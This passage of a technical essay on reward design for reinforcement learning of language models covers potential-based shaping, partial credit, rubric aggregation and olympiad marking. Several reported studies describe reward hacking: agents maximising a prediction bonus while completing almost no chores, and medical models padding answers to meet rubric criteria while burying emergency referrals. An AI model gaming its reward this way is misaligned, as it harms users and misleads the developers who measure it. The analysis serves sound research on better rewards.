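Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this solution into a general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. A state can be a position on a road or a half-written proof. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is:

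γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the potentials are bad guesses. Any other kind of bonus, except one that only rescales all the rewards, can change the best policy in some tasks, so it isn't safe if one knows nothing else about the task.

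The main step of the argument is easiest to see without discounting. If an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, its bonuses add up to:

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. With discounting, the same cancellation leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so subtracting Φ(s₀) changes every policy's total by the same amount and can't change how the policies rank.

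*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses. The theorem guarantees only that no policy can raise its total by going around the loop.

The other term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), depends on where the attempt ends. If a task never ends and γ is below 1, this term shrinks to zero. But proofs and exams do end, and they can end in different states. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the start has a potential of 0 and there is no discounting, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the policy learns to choose the ending with no reward.

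Grześ solves this by setting the potential to 0 wherever an attempt stops, including when it runs out of time. The bonus for the last move is then minus the potential of the state before it. This cancels all the credit the attempt has built up, so the two endings are again worth 0 and 100.

### Partial marks are not shaping

Suppose the potential of an unfinished proof is the number of marks it has earned. Reaching a milestone worth 2 marks gives a bonus of 2. If the proof stops there, the final-state condition cancels the bonus, and the total is 0. A complete proof also loses its bonuses, but gets 7 for solving the problem. The totals are the same as if the grader had given no partial credit.

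If the algorithm gives each answer a single score, as GRPO normally does, strict shaping therefore can't help with groups in which every answer scores 0. Eight failed proofs would still all total 0. Strict shaping can help only when the algorithm uses the rewards for individual steps.

A policy trained on rubric scores keeps its 2 marks for an unfinished proof, just as an olympiad contestant does. Those marks give GRPO something to compare, but they also change the goal from solving the problem to earning marks. For example, a policy might have a choice between a routine approach that always earns 2 marks and a bold one that solves the problem for 7 marks 20% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. The bold approach earns 1.4 marks on average, so a policy that maximises its marks will choose the routine one and never solve the problem. A right-or-wrong reward would favour the bold approach.

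If the routine approach earns 2 marks, the bold one is better only if it works more than 2/7 of the time (about 29%). If half-finished proofs earned 3.5 marks, it would have to work more than half the time. The low marks that olympiad graders give to unfinished work therefore have a second advantage in training, which is that they change the goal less. A policy that could solve every problem would still get the highest reward by solving them all. Partial credit causes trouble on problems that a policy solves only occasionally, and there GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can undo much of the benefit of low marks.

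In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training models on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero. But Verma also describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and advises making the reward depend on correctness once a policy starts to exploit a combination of rewards.

A bonus can cause trouble even if it adds almost nothing to the total. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) trained agents on tasks such as ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text-based environment. The agents got 10 points for completing a chore. They also had to predict what they would observe after each action, and got a bonus of 0.1 times the change in their prediction accuracy from one step to the next. Because these changes telescope, the bonuses could add up to at most 0.1 points over a whole attempt. The theorem doesn't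 cover this bonus, since the potential depends on the agent's own predictions.

In ALFWorld, the agents nevertheless learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no chores. All four attempts at a chore often failed, which left the bonus as the main difference between them, and GRPO's division scaled that difference up to full strength. The final success rate was 0% or 1% whether Wang set the bonus coefficient to 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of agents trained without the bonus. The effect was probably stronger here than it would be for whole proofs, because this version of GRPO compared single steps from all four attempts, and the advantages were as large as 5 to 9.

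Removing the division prevented the damage, but no version of the bonus measurably improved results over training without it in ALFWorld or WebShop, a simulated online shop.

### Rewards for the steps of a proof

Formal proofs are better suited to step-level rewards because a program can check each step. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean, a proof assistant in which a proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. Lean reports whether the whole proof is valid and, if not, where the first error occurs.

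Kim and Yun combined two signals. The whole proof got 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise, and GRPO converted these scores into advantages as usual. Each tactic also got a score of its own:

- 1 if the whole proof was valid.
- −0.05 if the proof failed but the tactic came before the first error.
- −0.1 if the tactic contained the first error or came after it.

They subtracted the group's average success rate from these scores and added the result to the advantage at the start of each tactic. They didn't divide the tactic scores by a standard deviation, so small differences stayed small. If all the attempts fail, the valid steps get −0.05 and the later ones −0.1. A correct step in a failed proof therefore gets no positive credit, but the update discourages it less than it discourages a mistake.

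Kim and Yun interpret their method as approximate potential-based shaping. The potential of an unfinished proof is the probability that someone could complete it, and it falls to zero after an error. This is close to the ideal potential, which according to Klassen is the expected total reward from each state under the best policy. But fixed scores of −0.05 and −0.1 don't telescope exactly, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

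The experiments used two models with about 7 billion parameters and 10,000 training examples. Before this training, the first model solved 56.7% of MiniF2F, a collection of formal competition problems, with 64 tries at each problem. Training on whole proofs alone raised this to about 57.9%, training on tactic scores alone raised it to only 56.8%, and training on both raised it to 59.2%. On ProofNet, a collection of formal university mathematics problems, the combined method and whole-proof training both solved 19.0%, slightly below the original 19.1%.

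For the other model, the combined method solved 57.8% of MiniF2F, compared with 57.4% for whole-proof training, and 18.5% of ProofNet, compared with 17.6%. The gains are small, and some are within the reported variation between runs, but the combined method did at least as well as whole-proof training in all four comparisons. The extra feedback took almost no extra work because Lean was already checking the proofs.

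The rule about the first error also seems to matter. When Kim and Yun scored later tactics individually, the first model's results fell from 59.2% to 58.2% on MiniF2F and from 19.0% to 18.3% on ProofNet. A step that Lean accepts after an error may be valid by itself, but the proof has already failed.

### Graded and right-or-wrong rewards compared

Code allows a cleaner comparison of all-or-nothing and partial credit, because the same tests can produce either reward. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a reward of 1 for passing every test, and 0 otherwise, with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems for 768 steps, with 16 attempts at each problem, and kept all other settings the same. They repeated the comparison for one model with RLOO, which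 doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The table shows the percentage of 403 new problems that each model solved completely, with a single try and with 16 tries.

| Model and algorithm | Right-or-wrong, 1 try | Graded, 1 try | Right-or-wrong, 16 tries | Graded, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
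| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With a single try, the graded reward made almost no difference, except that Qwen3-4B did worse with it. With 16 tries, the graded reward scored lower in every comparison, by about 2 percentage points. Under GRPO it sped up learning at first, but the right-or-wrong reward caught up. The early advantage was smaller under RLOO, possibly because GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards amplified partial credit while complete solutions were scarce.

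More elaborate versions didn't help much either. Giving harder tests more weight gave 40.4% with one try and 55.3% with 16 tries. Using the graded reward for the first 256 steps and then switching to the right-or-wrong reward gave 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as using the right-or-wrong reward throughout.

The graded reward produced many different scores. To find out why these hadn't helped, the researchers took 392 problems on which all 16 attempts had failed, and got a correct program for each from a stronger model. They then made one small training update from the failed attempts and measured whether the correct program became more likely. On most problems its likelihood barely changed, because some failed attempts pushed the policy towards the correct program and others pushed it away.

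A language model sorted the failures into near misses, which needed only small repairs, and programs that took the wrong approach. Of the problems, 318 had both kinds. On 116 of these, the best program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best near miss. On 225 of the 392 problems, the update reinforced at least one program with the wrong approach and discouraged at least one near miss.

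In one problem, for example, a program has to replace each number in a table with the product of all the others, keeping only the remainder after division by 12,345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers into an enormous product and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another attempt was closer to the right method but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. The first attempt therefore earned a higher graded reward, although the second was easier to turn into a correct program.

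Results from other tasks are mixed. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions using tools, and compared a reward for exactly matching the right answer with a graded reward based on how many words overlapped. The final test counted only exact matches. Averaged over five sets of questions, the model scored 48.0% with the exact-match reward and 48.2% with the graded one. The graded reward did better on two sets that require combining several facts (41.6% against 40.4%, and 22.9% against 21.1%), but lost most of this gain on the other three.

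The largest gains come from Bi, Liu and colleagues, who used rubrics of factual and procedural criteria in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025). Compared with GRPO-style training on verifiable rewards, their method improved average results by 7.0% in mathematics, 5.4% in physics, 8.4% in chemistry and 6.6% in general reasoning, across 14 tests. However, the model also revised its best attempts using the criteria they had failed, and then learned from the revised answers. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of partial credit from the effect of this extra guidance.

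A good rubric might also measure progress better than a count of passed tests. A pass rate gives credit for every special case that happens to work, while USEMO graders usually avoid giving credit for special cases. IOI subtasks reward slow programs, which is reasonable in a contest because contestants who can write one have shown more skill than those who can't. But in training, the same credit makes the model more likely to write the slow program again.

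## Adding up rubric criteria and what training does with the sum

### A sum or an overall rating

A pass rate is a sum in which every test has the same weight. Most rubric rewards are also sums, but they add up a judge's verdicts instead of test results. Gunjal and colleagues used only positive weights, but some rubrics give bad behaviour a negative weight, which lowers the score of an answer that shows it. Programs then divide the sum by the total of the positive weights alone and set any negative result to 0.

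One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical collection is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Two of the rubric's seven criteria are essential: applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq. With the weights from the training runs, all seven add up to 5.3.

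Suppose one answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly and recommends the full 780 mEq. It meets an essential criterion (1.0) and an important one (0.7), for a reward of 1.7 ÷ 5.3, or about 0.32. Another answer just says to give 150 mEq, which meets one essential criterion and earns about 0.19. The first answer is dangerous but scores higher, because the wrong dose counts as just one unmet criterion out of seven.

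The alternative is for the judge to give the answer a single rating, from 1 to 10, against the whole rubric. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They used the single rating as the reward for their best model. A judge giving an overall rating can treat the wrong dose as decisive, but it doesn't have to, and the rating doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

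Gunjal and colleagues write that fixed sums "can be brittle" and that the weights are hard to tune, but that a sum is easier to interpret and control. They therefore leave the choice to the developer. Models trained with either method beat the untrained model. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and free of errors.

The exact weights seem to have mattered little, and including more criteria helped more than weighting them carefully. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with complete rubrics scored 37.2%. Training without the importance labels gave 38.8%, training without the pitfalls gave 37.2%, and training with only the essential criteria gave 34.9%.

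HealthBench scores are also weighted sums of criteria, though, so they can keep rising even if a policy learns to meet individual criteria at the expense of the answer as a whole.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested for this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The medical runs used prompts from RubricHub, a public collection with around 30 criteria per medical prompt. ByteDance's Doubao-mini judged every criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted sum of those judgments. GRPO training ran for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers to each. The researchers repeated every run with three random seeds.

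A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then marked the trained models' answers to HealthBench questions in two ways. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each question, the kind of score that training raises and papers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that practising clinicians agreed on and that training never used. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

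For the 4B model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early. In a repeat of the 4B runs on 300 prompts, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8.

After training, the 4B model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, up from 3,000, even though the reward penalized very long answers. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that a referral to emergency care should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

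DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure of agreement), but it did noticeably worse on criteria about complex responses. How far scores fell depended heavily on the judge. On the same physicians' criteria, scores from GPT-5.6-luna fell from 33.7 to 14.4, while scores from Doubao-lite, a model related to the training judge, fell only from 78.0 to 69.8.

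All three judges agree on the direction, and so do comparisons without a rubric. In blind comparisons, two judges saw pairs of medical answers, one from the untrained model and one from the trained model. With ties and inconsistent verdicts excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues had seen the same reversal and attributed it to rubrics that leave out important failures.

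### Editing answers before training

A fault in the reward itself should be visible before any training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to resemble the trained models' habits, and measured how the reward changed. The table gives the changes in points out of 100 under four rewards. "Grouped" means that the criteria in a group earn their weight only if all of them are met. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also rewrites each group and adds conditions under which the group fails.

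| Edit | Plain sum | Grouped | Overall rating | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

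Under the plain sum, naming an item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, less than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. A policy could do both and gain about 6 points. Chen tries to keep this kind of name-dropping from earning marks in olympiad schemes.

Deleting the key recommendation also lowered the score only slightly under the other three rewards. With grouped criteria, this is probably because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group that contained the advice, so they had no credit there to lose. Before training, the clearest effect of grouping is to stop rewarding easy additions, and it does little to penalize omissions.

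### What each criterion is worth to the policy

A short calculation shows the difference between a sum and a group. Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria, which the policy meets with probabilities p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.9 and p₃ = 0.2. The first two might be reminding the patient to drink fluids and listing common causes, and the third might be deciding whether the patient needs emergency care.

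Under a sum, the expected reward is:

(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) ÷ 3 = 2.0 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67

Each criterion contributes one third of the reward, so getting the emergency decision right 10 percentage points more often adds about 0.033, as does the same improvement in reminding people to drink.

If the three criteria form a group that counts only when all of them hold, and the policy meets them independently of each other, the expected reward is:

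p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162

The rate of change for each criterion is now the product of the other two probabilities. This is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard criterion and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for each easy one, so an improvement in the emergency decision counts four and a half times as much as an equal improvement in either of the others.

In a rubric with several groups, this product is multiplied by the group's share of the total weight. So a criterion is worth most when the policy usually meets the others in its group, and almost nothing when it usually doesn't.

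The olympiad rule "2 + 2 = 7" lies between the two. If a contestant completes the halves of a problem with probabilities p and q, again independently, the expected score is 2p + 2q + 3pq. It rises with p at a rate of 2 + 3q, and with q at a rate of 2 + 3p. The table compares three rules for a problem with an easy half (probability 0.9) and a hard half (0.2), and gives the expected marks gained by raising one probability by 10 percentage points.

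| Rule | Expected score | Gain from the hard half | Gain from the easy half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 marks for each half | 3.85 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "2 + 2 = 7" | 2.74 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 7 marks for both halves, otherwise 0 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

Olympiad graders adopted their rule to rank contestants fairly, but in training the same rule would also give more of the reward for the half that is hard for the policy.

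Rewarding criteria at equal rates does harm only because some are harder to meet than others. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model can easily add a reminder about fluids, because it learned such phrases long before this training, while a correct emergency decision requires clinical reasoning that it doesn't reliably have. With three criteria, the problem would be short-lived. The two easy ones can rise only from 0.9 to 1, which adds less than 0.07 to the reward, and after that only the hard one is left to improve. But with 30 criteria, most of them unmet at the start, a policy can keep raising its reward for a long time by meeting the easy ones.

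This argument is about which policy earns the highest reward, but it doesn't prove that GRPO will find that policy. The evidence for that comes from the training runs.

### Grouping the criteria

ProRubric changes the rubric once, before training. A language model sorts the criteria for a prompt into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the group doesn't count, whatever else the answer contains. Each group's weight is the sum of the weights of its criteria, and the judge gives one verdict per group.

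For example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, which ProRubric turns into four groups:

- Recognising the emergency (59). This fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation, doesn't advise the patient not to eat or drink, or treats the situation as non-urgent.
- Explaining the possible causes (118). This fails if the answer mentions only harmless causes or gives a definite diagnosis, for instance.
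- Describing the likely examination and tests (36). This fails if the answer leaves out CT scans of both regions.
- Communicating clearly (20). This fails if the answer uses unexplained jargon or doesn't end by repeating the main safety message.

The groups' weights still add up, as subtask scores do at the International Olympiad in Informatics. Under ProRubric, an answer can't make up for a failure by meeting other criteria in the same group, but it can still earn points from other groups. An answer that misses the emergency but satisfies the other three groups earns 174 out of 233, or about 0.75. The emergency has only half the weight of the list of causes because more of the original weight happened to fall on causes.

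The next table gives the medical results for the 4B model, with each trained version averaged over three seeds. The researchers changed one part of the training at a time to find out what caused the fall in appropriateness.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Plain sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
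| Plain sum, moderate KL penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Plain sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Plain sum, one extra criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

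Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. Reweighting the criteria didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and subtracted points for needless tests. But when the scores are summed, the policy can still make up for failing a heavily weighted criterion by meeting others.

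A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the untrained model's probabilities. At the moderate setting, the plain sum lost most of its coverage gain, and appropriateness did not recover. At the strong setting, appropriateness recovered, but mainly because the policy had hardly changed. ProRubric benefited more from the penalty, reaching 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage at the moderate setting, with answers averaging 4,900 characters.

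Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and the overall rating recovered 10.7. Results for the 8B model were similar, with appropriateness of 29.5 under the plain sum, about 41 with grouped criteria, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with an overall rating. Apart from ProRubric's rewording, the criteria were the same throughout, so the way they were combined accounts for part of the lost points.

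It doesn't account for all of it, and another remedy is also fairly effective. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. It had about as much weight as one of ProRubric's groups. This raised the plain sum's appropriateness score to 34.2, nearly as high as grouping did. It also helped the other methods, and raised ProRubric's appropriateness score to 43.1 and its overall rating to 44.1. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method, because it is almost the same as the physicians' criteria. Still, a developer who knows what is going wrong can evidently fix some of it with one well-chosen criterion, which is consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation.

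### All-or-nothing credit within a group

The experiments don't support making groups as strict as possible, though the calculation with three criteria might suggest it. In one version of ProRubric, the judge gave each group a score from 0 to 3 instead of a yes or no. This version did about as well as the strict one on both measures, and so did the overall rating, which is also graded. The researchers therefore don't claim that all-or-nothing credit is better. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns its own separate reward.

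Strictness can also leave GRPO with less training signal. With all the criteria in a single group, appropriateness was as high as with several groups, but coverage was lower, at 33.5, and about two thirds of the sets of eight answers had identical rewards and so provided no training signal. A rough calculation gives a similar proportion. If an answer meets each of 28 criteria 90% of the time, independently, it meets all of them only about 5% of the time, and all eight answers fail about 65% of the time. Two to five groups are a compromise between a long list of easily met criteria and a pass/fail test.

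Even the best of these methods, ProRubric, left the model with a lower score on the physicians' criteria than before training (36.8, down from 54.1), and its answers were still more than three times as long. The researchers regard this as a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that leave out most of what the rubrics require. When two other models judged whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually chose ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80% of decided cases.

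Training the models to imitate RubricHub's sample answers, each the best of six by rubric score, was simpler and did better in medicine. The 4B model then reached 66.3 for appropriateness, above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on HealthBench coverage. So the same rubrics did no such harm when they were used only to select answers to copy. But after imitation training, the 4B model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, and the 8B model lost 12 on GPQA-Diamond, a similar science test, where ProRubric gained about 7.

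### Where a plain sum did less harm

The researchers also trained models for science, dialogue and writing. To compare the four domains, they used a different measure of appropriateness, with the same four criteria in each: the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, contains only useful material without repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. They also repeated two of the edits in each domain. All figures are point changes from the untrained 4B model.

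| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance | Appropriateness after plain-sum training | Appropriateness after ProRubric training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Medicine did worst, and naming an item also earned the most credit there. In science, a typical criterion requires a specific derivation, so mentioning the right term doesn't satisfy it. But the plain sum still rewarded correct but unrequested material, and the science answers became longer and less focused. Regrouping the original criteria helped here by at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups.

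Writing is the exception, because plain-sum training made the responses much more appropriate even though the two edits changed the reward by about as much as in dialogue. The researchers suggest that writing models may work extra material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question open. The edit test can therefore reveal a weakness in a reward, but it can't reliably predict what training will do with it. Rubrics also differ across domains, averaging 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the others, so it is hard to tell whether the task or the rubric matters more.

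A reward that counts items is a reasonable choice when the user wants breadth, such as a list of every known method. On ResearchQA, a test of answers to scholarly questions, the 4B model scored 62.9 after plain-sum training and 61.1 after training with ProRubric, when it tended to summarise the main approaches and leave out minor ones.

### Vetoes and essential criteria

Other developers still add up the criteria but don't let points earned elsewhere make up for certain failures. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, adds up the positive criteria but cancels all credit for the answer and the criteria if the judge confirms a pitfall. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to use tools safely, groups criteria into several dimensions and gives a whole dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks one of that dimension's non-negotiable rules. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*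 (2026) criticizes plain sums because they ignore cases in which one criterion depends on another, much as a dependent mark depends on another mark.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest of these rules. It divides criteria into essential and additional ones and scores each from 0 to 1. The reward is 0 if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it meets two or more of them only partly. Otherwise the reward is the usual weighted sum, so the additional criteria count only if the answer passes the test on the essential ones. An olympiad grader similarly decides whether a script has all the main ideas, but a contestant who misses one can still get a point or two.

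In the bicarbonate example, this rule would give 0 to the answer that recommends the full 780 mEq. It would also give 0 to the short answer with the correct dose, because that answer doesn't apply the formula, which is also essential. Mislabelling a criterion matters far more under a veto than in a sum, where it only shifts the score a little. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical collection, a language model wrote the labels and marked about 31% of criteria as essential, or between two and three per question.

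Yu and colleagues' method raised average results on 15 image benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with a right-or-wrong reward, depending on the training data. The method also changed how the verifier checked answers and how the program rescaled scores, so this comparison doesn't show how much the essential criteria contributed to the gain.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

A sum may not follow the weights its author chose. Many judges can give a confidence score instead of a yes or no, for example by comparing the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as its average score on answers that meet it minus its average score on answers that don't. A criterion's real influence on the reward is its weight multiplied by this gain.

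Suppose three criteria have equal weights but gains of 30, 8 and 8, because the judge is much more decisive about the first. An answer that meets only the first criterion scores, on average, 30 ÷ 3 = 10 points more than an answer that meets none. An answer that meets only the other two scores 16 ÷ 3, or about 5.3, points more. If all three criteria are supposed to matter equally, the answer that meets two should score higher than the answer that meets one, but it scores lower.

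With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains varied widely. Fan and colleagues found that, when one answer truly met more criteria than the other, the sum of confidence scores ranked 99% of pairs correctly if the unequal gains favoured the better answer, but only 86% if they favoured the worse one.

Making all the gains equal reduced the share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the true labels to do it. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random errors in that criterion's scores. With yes-or-no verdicts, the share was only 31.4%, partly because they produce so many ties. Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers, and recalculate the limit for each group of answers in GRPO. This method produced the best rankings of those they compared, and the best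 WritingBench score when they used it as a training reward.

By their standard, a ranking is correct if it puts the answer that meets more criteria first. That suits a rubric whose criteria are equally important, but an accurate judge of the medical answers would then have to rank an answer that makes many minor points above one that promptly refers the patient to hospital.

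## Alternative solutions, carried-forward errors and repeated attempts

### Methods outside the scheme

A marking scheme's criteria have to fit the answer being marked, however the scheme combines them. A contestant who solves a problem by an unexpected method may meet hardly any of the criteria and still deserve full marks.

Chen advises authors to write a separate list of items for each class of approach. Some items can appear on every list, but graders never add items that belong to different approaches, and they usually award the highest total from any one list. The USEMO scheme for finding every n for which 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n divisors has two lists, one for each official solution. The second solution estimates how many different primes divide 2ⁿ − 1, and proving that n must be 6 or a power of a prime earns 3 points. A contestant who proves this and also earns the 2 points for the perfect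 square in the first solution gets 3 points rather than 5, because progress on one proof doesn't necessarily help to finish the other.

School examiners follow the same rule. If a mark scheme gives alternative methods, AQA tells examiners to use the one that earns the student the most marks, and never to combine marks from two methods.

Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026) describes each mark in two schemes. The illustrative scheme shows the working that markers commonly see, and the generic scheme states what the mark is for. Markers use the generic scheme only when a candidate's method isn't in the illustrative one, and they have to ask a team leader if they are still unsure. In one question, for example, candidates have to express a vector in terms of three others. The illustrative scheme goes from M to N through B and C, but the generic scheme requires only "an appropriate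 pathway", so a candidate who takes another route can get the same mark.

For scripts that fit none of the lists, Chen leaves the decision to one person, the problem captain, so two contestants with the same strange idea should get the same score. This works as long as there are only a few such scripts.

### Turbo the snail

A proof can sometimes guarantee success within a fixed number of attempts. In Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO, Turbo the snail has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column contains more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top and starts a new attempt, remembering what he has found. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that is always enough, which is 3.

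If Turbo uses his first attempt to search the second row and finds its monster away from the edge, the rest of that monster's column is safe, because a column can't contain two monsters. He can reach the cells below the monster by going down a neighbouring column to the third row and stepping sideways, from either the left or the right. The third row's single monster can block only one of these routes, so two more attempts are enough. If the first monster is at the edge, there is only one way around it, and Turbo needs a cleverer route.

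vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, recalls that the scheme had items labelled A to K, but only G and H mattered for almost all scripts. Item G gave 1 point for the idea in the easier case. Item H gave 1 point for the idea in the harder one, which is to find two monsters, possibly far apart, such that Turbo can cut behind the upper one. Because the coordinators had classified the optimal strategies beforehand, they could word both items to cover all of them. The wording was watertight but clumsy, and vEnhance spent several meetings explaining it to team leaders with prepared figures. Most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7.

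Few problems allow this. For Problem 3 in 2025, the correct solutions also passed through common milestones, but the scheme didn't cover several situations that came up. The coordinators had spent a long time arguing about a deduction that, as far as vEnhance knows, no script needed.

### Rubrics written from reference answers

Training rubrics often come from a reference answer, as in the medical collection of Gunjal and colleagues, so they can easily leave out other valid answers. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made rubrics for 16,000 mathematics problems by having GPT-5 compare its own correct and incorrect solutions. In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). The rubric gives credit for multiplying the equations to get 12, expanding the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtracting 2 to get 10, with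 a bonus for doing this without finding x or y.

A student could instead clear the fractions to get xy + 1 = 3y and xy + 1 = 4x, so y = 4x/3 and 4x² − 12x + 3 = 0. Then xy = 5 ± 2√6, and the answer is 10 either way. This solution is longer but valid. Read literally, the rubric gives it credit only for the final answer, not for the three steps or the bonus. The judge's instructions don't mention other methods. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 compare several solutions so that a rubric wouldn't depend on just one, but they acknowledge that some valid strategies may still be underrepresented.

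A student who loses marks this way still knows the method, but training can make a policy less likely to use it again. Suppose a policy attempts an olympiad problem eight times. Four attempts prove the result by the reference method and get 7 marks each, and three fail and get 0. The eighth is a valid proof by another method, but the verifier matches it to rubric items worth only 3 marks. The group's mean is 3.875, so GRPO gives the valid proof an advantage of about −0.27 and discourages it. If the other seven attempts had all failed, its advantage would have been 2.65 for the same 3 marks. A narrow rubric therefore does the most harm after the policy has learned the reference method.

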